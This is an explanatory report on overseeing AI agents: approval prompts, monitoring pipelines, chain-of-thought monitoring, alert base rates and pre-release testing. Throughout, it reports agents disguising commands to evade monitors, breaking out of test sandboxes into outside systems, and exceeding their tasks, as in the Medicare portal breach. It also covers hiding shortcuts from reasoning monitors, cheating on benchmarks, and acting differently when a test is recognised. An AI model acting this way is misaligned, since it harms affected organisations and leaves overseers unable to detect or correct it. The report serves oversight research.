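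Hossain and colleagues tested different ways of presenting requests to approve an AI agent's actions on 80 volunteers. With an ordinary approval request, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions. When they could also see the exact details of the action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. They approved 24.2% when a display organised the same facts around the action's overall effect, such as sending out a file built from raw invoice data. The difference between this display and the log could be due to chance. With this display, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

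Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert. A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

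Users can also review a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the purpose of the work, and users see it before the work starts, when changing course is easy. The higher rejection rate suggests that people pay attention to plans, but they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design.

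There is also evidence against relying on plan review. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that plausible-looking plans easily misled users. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and users were involved as necessary while it was carried out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) argues that people are better at catching errors in a specific action, such as an email about to be sent, than at improving a plan.

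People can review both the plan and a few important actions. If a billing error has affected many customers, someone at the firm could approve the assistant's plan for refunding them, then check the final list of names and amounts before any money goes out. Approving the plan alone wouldn't be enough, because it may not be clear who is owed what until the assistant has gone through the accounts. If the assistant finishes overnight, the refunds have to wait until morning. That delay does little harm, but the same wait could be expensive for a firm whose agent needs approval to restart a failed server.

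## Monitoring what agents do

If a server fails at three in the morning, a firm may prefer to let its agent restart the server at once and check the work afterwards. Checking afterwards doesn't hold up useful work, and it can take into account what an action led to. But the action has already happened, so the check helps only if somebody can then limit the damage or prevent a repeat. That requires five conditions:

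1. The activity is covered, meaning that the monitor receives a record of it.
2. The record is informative enough to tell a bad action from an acceptable one.
3. The monitor recognises the problem.
4. Someone who can act is told in time.
5. That person can stop the agent, or undo or contain what it did.

Suppose the small firm's assistant emails the customer list to a stranger on a Friday night. Monitoring fails if the harness doesn't log emails, or if the log leaves out attachments. It also fails if the monitor misclassifies the stranger as a supplier, if nobody reads the alert until Monday, or if the person who reads it can't suspend the assistant. If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 77% of the time.

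### The evidence that monitoring works

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. It read everything an agent saw and did, including tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers). The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

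The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one odd case, after an automated process had sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, the agent started writing instructions to delete the user's login keys. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as some they had not reported. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage, or any agent pursuing a hidden goal. Most of the problems came from agents being too eager to work around whatever kept them from finishing their tasks.

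This system does well on most of the five conditions. Coverage was nearly complete, the record was detailed, and a person saw serious cases quickly. Recognition is harder to judge. Employees report only what they notice, so matching their reports is a weak test, and a better one would use agents that try to evade the monitor. A monitor might also deliberately overlook misbehavior by agents built on similar models. To guard against this, OpenAI checked each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

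METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a broader reason for optimism. It lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied".

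That is plausible for these 44 cases, because the evidence was still there for someone to read. But the cases don't show what share of all incidents monitoring would catch, because a case enters the catalogue only after somebody has noticed it. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

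The observation that agents do not interfere with monitors may also be going out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The same month, METR reported that a review of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had found gaps, including several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored.

### Activity that nobody was monitoring

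OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to coding by its staff. Companies also run agents in training and in tests, where some of the worst monitoring failures have happened.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

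Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, found all three the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 12 weeks had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

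The search also missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic later reported that the runs included a fourth incident, from January.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The office had good reason to ask, because the number of transcripts scanned shows how much work went into a search but not what the search left out.

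Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, but the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and would have missed any harmful action that left no such sign.

A single setting can also leave a lot of activity unmonitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking anything on the platforms its outside contractors used and turned off the logging of suspicious messages. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models with the flag on, from May 2025 to April 2026. These were conversations with people rather than agent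 work, but the same mistake could affect an agent. It would be hard to notice, because a disabled monitor sends no alerts, just like one that finds nothing wrong.

### What written reasoning adds to the record

A log of commands shows what an agent did but often not why. If the firm's assistant sends a spreadsheet to an outside address, the log may look the same whether the assistant was answering a customer's request or ignoring a rule so that it could close a ticket faster. The assistant's chain of thought can show which it was doing. OpenAI researchers found that a monitor could catch far more cheating on coding tasks if it read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was a weaker model than the one it was checking.

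However, the reasoning is useful only if the model continues to write down what matters. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Some attempts score well by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the developer also lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. The penalty does not favour honesty over concealment, and a model that conceals its shortcuts also keeps the high scores they earn.

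Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while shortcut-associated features of its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

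Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have found 89 openly mentioned shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone watching the monitor's count would have thought the model was improving, although it was taking more shortcuts than before.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But this was only one small run, and we don't know how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Even with the penalty, most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning at the end, so it had become weaker evidence but was still useful.

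OpenAI has made the same mistake as Google. It has a policy against scoring models' reasoning in training, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model it was using as a monitor in March. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Avoiding this mistake therefore depends partly on careful engineering, and customers who buy access to a model can't easily check that the developer got it right.

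### When the monitor accepts a bad explanation

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it is long. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

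Anthropic later ran its monitors on the transcripts to see what they would have caught. A new monitor that reads the reasoning after a run caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one. In that case, it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated, and so concluded that nobody was being harmed.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's written explanation is therefore a clue to why it acted, but the reviewer needs to compare it with the rest of the record.

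One partial solution is to hide the explanation from the monitor, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In the same exercise, auto mode would have blocked two of the three July incidents. A firm could also run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, then investigate when they disagree. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably, but incidents are easier to catch when the monitor's designers already know about them.

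### A few bad actions among a million

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take one million actions a month and one in 10,000 is bad. That makes 100 bad actions and 999,900 acceptable ones. Suppose also that the monitor has a false negative rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode on two samples of real actions. The month's alerts would then be:

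- true alerts: 100 × 0.83 = 83
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- share of alerts that are true: 83 / 4,083 ≈ 2%

Reviewers would have to go through about 49 alerts to find each bad action, and another 17 bad actions would raise no alert at all. The result depends heavily on how common bad actions are:

| Bad actions | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
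| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |

When agents are safer, each alert is therefore less likely to be real, though there are also fewer bad actions to find. Catching every bad action would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 2% to 2.4% (100 of 4,100). Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would instead raise that share to 17%.

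If each alert takes five minutes to review, the month's alerts take about 340 hours, roughly the full-time work of two people. At $50 an hour, that costs about $17,000, or $205 for each bad action flagged. Whether that is cheap or expensive depends on how much harm the typical bad action does, which could range from mislabeling a support ticket to deleting a database.

Five minutes may also be too little. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) discuss a bank whose agents handle new clients. When a monitor flags a possible violation, the reviewer needs knowledge of banking to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. The company would find only about 40 of the 100 bad actions if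 its two reviewers got tired and dismissed half of the true alerts.

The calculation is rough. Auto mode checks actions one at a time before they run, while a monitor that reads a whole trajectory has more evidence and could do better. Such a monitor could also combine several alerts about one run into a single case. Since agents' mistakes tend to cluster, the 83 true alerts might come from only a few runs.

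Anthropic's wider search had the same problem on a much larger scale. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so the search flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each run that contained an incident. The first stage looked for internet access, not harm, so most of the flags were correct. But reading every flagged transcript, at five minutes each, would have taken people more than 750,000 hours. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, so the result depends on how well Claude recognised a serious incident.

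Monitoring systems often run a light check first and a thorough one second to limit computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one on the small share it flags. However, the thorough check can't catch dangerous content that the light check misses.

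They also recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than, for example, an agent that summarises meetings. This is sensible, since reviewing either agent takes similar effort but missing a high-stakes agent's mistake does more harm. Another idea they take from cybersecurity is sampling, such as logging one data packet in every 1,000. Sampling works for patterns that repeat, but it is nearly useless for catching a single disastrous action, because a sample of one in 1,000 would miss that action 99.9% of the time.

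### How late the warnings came

Sometimes the organisation recognises the problem, but the warning comes too late or goes to the wrong place. The organisation may be slow to detect the problem, to escalate it to someone with the authority to respond, or to notify the people affected.

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta gave an engineer faulty guidance. The engineer followed it, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who shouldn't have had access. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the incident lasted about two hours and triggered a "Sev-1" alert, a high-severity internal alarm. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, adds that the agent acted without approval.

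Srikumar and Nguyen write that the exposure lasted two hours before anyone noticed it, which would make detection the slow step. Knowles writes that the whole incident lasted two hours, which could include the time taken to close the access. The alert at least shows that Meta escalated the problem once somebody had noticed it. The incident would also be hard to catch with a monitor that reads only an agent's tool calls, because a person carried out the step that exposed the data.

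The breach of an Australian government website in June took far longer to become known. OpenAI had asked an agent to find public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the agent struggled to find the published figures and went beyond the task by breaking into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and running commands there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

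Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past runs prompted by the July incident. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office first heard about the breach nine days after the email.

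All three kinds of delay occurred here. Detection took the longest, but OpenAI then waited four weeks to notify the agency, and the Australian government was slow to pass the warning upwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI may have needed some of the four weeks to work out what the agent had done. Even then, OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. EconoTimes later reported, citing OpenAI, that the agent had obtained some. An earlier warning that admitted uncertainty would have let the agency start its own investigation sooner.

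| Incident | Until the company noticed | Until it notified those affected | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 3 more days | Detection |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | At least 6 months | Date not published | Detection |
| Meta data exposure | 2 hours at most | Not reported | Probably detection |
| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | 29 more days | Detection, then notification |

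The July incident at OpenAI seems to fit the pattern too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agent had broken into another company.

These cases don't show that monitors usually miss incidents, because in the Anthropic and Medicare cases nobody seems to have been reading the records as the agents worked. Reviews found the incidents once the companies looked, which supports METR's claim that routine monitoring could catch such incidents "if applied". Much depends on that condition, since even these companies, which are among those with the most money and expertise for monitoring, don't seem to have met it.

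### Stopping the agent in time

The faster an agent can do harm, the sooner a warning has to arrive. Anthropic's four incidents happened in runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Someone reviewing an alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for its coding agents, could probably have ended most of these runs before much of the damage was done. That would have been too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

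PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package from Mythos 5 after roughly an hour, which is quick compared with the other cases. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Removing the package prevented more downloads but couldn't take back the stolen details.

A stop command may also fail when it is needed. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test harness incorrectly. The model then broke into an outside system and carried on until it had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. Nobody had chosen that limit as a way to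 stop the agent. Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone either. A firm should therefore have a way to stop an agent that works without the agent's cooperation, and should test it before it is needed.

Some people would skip much of this monitoring and put their effort into restricting agents instead. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions assume someone can predict the failures, while monitoring exists for the ones nobody predicted. They are partly right. Few people would have thought to forbid the disguised commands that some agents wrote, for example. But a restriction can sometimes prevent a failure even if nobody predicted how it would happen. A token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent's reasons. Monitoring is better for finding out which restrictions are missing, but once somebody knows what to restrict, a restriction is better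 at preventing the harm.

The problem is more basic at a small firm, where nobody is awake to read the alerts. The firm could let the monitor suspend the assistant automatically and review the case in the morning. But if the assistant takes 1,000 actions a night and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of them, the monitor would suspend it by mistake on about 98% of nights. The firm could instead limit automatic suspension to alerts about irreversible actions. If the assistant takes eight of those actions a night, the same error rate would cause about one mistaken suspension a month. The suspension would come too late to stop the action that triggered it, but it would prevent the next one.

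## What pre-release tests can and cannot show

Tests before release can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring can, while the agent still has no access to real accounts. This depends on the sandbox containing the agent, which it failed to do in several tests in 2026. Suppose the small firm tries its assistant on 500 old support tickets and the assistant never emails out customer data. That is good evidence about how this model behaves on similar tickets with the same harness, tools and instructions. It is much weaker evidence about the same assistant with a newer model, a larger database or permission to issue refunds.

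### What different tests measure

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can exploit a security flaw. A propensity test measures what it tends to do, such as whether it ignores a restriction to finish a job. A safeguard test measures how well a protection around the model, such as a filter for dangerous questions, withstands attempts to get past it.

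A test that shows a model can delete a database doesn't show how often it would do so without permission, which may be almost never. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for abilities in general, and adds that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that people use in deployment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate and borderline security work at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Leaving out the safeguards makes sense for studying the model, because a good filter could hide bad behaviour. But customers can't tell from these results how often the finished product, with its safeguards, would help an attacker.

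The tests most relevant to overstepping measure propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card, reports separate tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and respect the decisions of an automatic reviewer.

### How much a clean result proves

By the same formula as for repeated actions, an agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent test tasks without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

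(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is therefore 0.1%, which leaves room for 1,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
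| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show it. If the firm's assistant handles 1,000 tickets a month, a test with no failures on 3,000 tickets can't rule out an average of one failure a month. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1,600 in a million.

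Testers often have fewer independent trials than they seem to. If they run 100 tasks 30 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the 3,000 runs amount to only about 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%. AuthorizationBench found that oversteps concentrate in particular tasks. The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only three-quarters of them, the bound rises to 4/n.

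The formula doesn't work for attackers. It treats the test tasks as a random sample of what the agent will meet, but an attacker searches for whatever gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harmful requests that got past a model's safety training just because someone had put them in the past tense. A filter that has stopped 3,000 known attacks might still fail every time against a new one.

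### Counting oversteps as well as harm

Testers who record only harmful outcomes discard much of their evidence. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks, and one overstep in 100 does harm. Over 3,000 tasks, testers should see about 60 oversteps. If they record only harm, they have a 55% chance of finding no problem, even though the agent would do harm about 200 times in a million tasks.

Whether an overstep does harm often depends on the agent's environment. An agent that uses a login it found in an unrelated file may do no harm in a sandbox and simply finish the job early. PocketOS lost its database when an agent did the same with a more powerful login. The rate of overstepping in a test is therefore more likely to match the rate in real work than the rate of harm is, although neither will match exactly.

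Testers have to examine an agent's trajectory, not just the final result, to count oversteps. This was one of the main lessons from the *International joint testing exercise* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which the European Commission and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere tested agents. They found that a record of an agent's reasoning could reveal unsafe behaviour even when the task ended harmlessly.

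Judging the steps an agent took is harder than checking its result, though. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour in the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and their verdicts differed from human reviewers' about 23% and 28% of the time. In most of the nine languages tested, the models were more lenient than the reviewers. A developer that relies on such a judge may therefore underreport how often its agents overstep.

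### How small changes in method affect results

Even with a fixed set of tasks, results can depend on details that headline figures rarely include. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, participants varied the settings for two openly available models. One model's accuracy fell as they raised the temperature, which makes output more random, while the other's hardly changed. The result of comparing the two models could therefore depend on the temperature the testers picked.

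In the third joint exercise, doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Changing a single tool or prompt also made little difference to overall success rates. The two earlier exercises had found that small changes could have large effects, so the evidence is mixed. The third exercise also tried few variations and had limited statistical power.

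Faults in the test environment may matter more. On 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into bugs in their virtual machines (simulated computers). The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have made the agents look less capable than they were, which would understate the risk in a test of dangerous abilities.

### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that performance on pre-release tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report calls this the evaluation gap and gives three main reasons for it.

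Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. For example, a model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, and so appear to understand more than it does. A model can also recognise a well-known test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model identified a test of web research, then found and decrypted its answers. A score obtained this way is very weak evidence of how well the model can do research.

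Good test scores may also fail to carry over to real conversations. In one study cited in the report, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

Finally, testers can't anticipate every situation. This is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's next situation depends partly on what it has already done. The firm's 500 old tickets, for example, can't show how customers would respond to the assistant's mistakes. A short test also can't reproduce months of accumulated memory, or later changes to the agent's model and tools.

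The report's conclusion covers general-purpose AI as a whole, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots. It gives no figure for how far agents' safety test results differ from their behavior in practice. It does say that the gap between test results and real-world performance often makes systems look more useful than they are, but this doesn't show whether tests make them look safer or more dangerous.

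### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is one cause of the gap and has received a lot of attention in 2026. A model with this ability could behave differently in tests than in real use, and even a perfectly designed set of tasks would then produce misleading results.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell tests from real interactions. They gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked, in several different ways, whether each came from a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source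 families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked directly. They don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested while it works, or acts on its conclusion. The tests in the collection also included many short questions, while the real interactions included many coding sessions, so part of the score may reflect differences in subject matter. Li and colleagues also found that the ratings were biased by which model wrote the interaction. All the models rated interactions written by Claude as more like real use, and the identity of the writing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings.

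A second method is to count how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, that the evaluator Neo Research had found signs of test awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness had risen in Chinese models from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

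Models rarely mention being tested in other evaluations. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), a study of how models respond to cues about people's preferences, the rate of such mentions stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Kimi K2.6 was one of the four exceptions. The rate therefore depends heavily on the tasks. It is also only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

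To get around that problem, Anthropic looks at signals inside the model. In an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal signals connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

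The audits use artificial situations, so the 43% figure does not apply to ordinary use. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that noticed a test could have behaved better, worse or just differently, and how far to trust the audit depends on which of these happened.

### Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

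A model could plausibly behave worse or better after release than it did in testing. Li and colleagues point out that it may behave well in a test because it recognises that its safety is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

The most relevant study for agents is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

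Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling an agent what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning it would respect in ordinary work. This suggests that some tests make agents look more dangerous than they are, although it is hard to be sure that a test and a real situation are equally difficult.

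*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that suggests the opposite. Claude Fable 5.2 had a built-in opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

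peralice did this work in a couple of days, used a single task for the comparison and calls the results very tentative. But there was another reason for suspicion. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other artificial tasks, yet it did cheat on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that had an exploitable flaw. Its good record might partly reflect an ability to recognise artificial temptations.

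The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, the information that made a difference was about the test's purpose.

Reducing awareness is a more direct way to measure its effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to produce a particular marker when it appeared to be under test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity, which worked less well than the prompts.

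That experiment shows that awareness can be reduced in a model built to react to it. There is also some evidence from models not built that way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which such changes to a model's internal activity made it behave more as it does in deployment. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

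A developer can't correct a safety score for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error may be large for one model and negligible for another, and its direction can vary too. Reporting results with and without an attempt to reduce that awareness would at least show how sensitive the score is to it.

### What companies disclose

A firm choosing an agent often has no safety results to interpret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. It documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

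These figures count what companies disclosed, so they don't show how much testing was done. Arora and colleagues restate the second figure as 23 agents having no third-party testing, which goes further than the index does, though they caution that a lack of disclosure doesn't imply a lack of internal tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some companies may have published results since.

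The gap is especially wide for tests of complete agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Most of the other agents combine a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with another company's harness, so the model developer's tests don't cover the whole product. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results. If a customer adds its own tools and permissions to an agent, nobody else has tested the resulting system.

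### Decisions based on tests

Developers sometimes change a release because of test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic has also changed how it releases models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos. Because the model scored so highly on tests of hacking ability, Anthropic widened the safety margin on Fable's filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It kept the same arrangement for *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

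These effects of testing are real, but they mostly protect against people who misuse a model. A filter on biology questions won't stop an assistant from emailing the wrong spreadsheet. The same system card contains a less encouraging example on misalignment. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were unplanned, so the change did not come from a test measuring what it was designed to measure.

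It also matters whether anyone has decided in advance which result would change the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newest model hasn't crossed its next threshold for biological risk, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have crossed it. Without a score set in advance, a company can always find a reason to accept a slightly worse result.

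Governments face the same problem when they rely on tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the United States, China and the European Union are among the governments that have called for and begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, published safety protocols and incident reporting. It also notes that there is no established way to check a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

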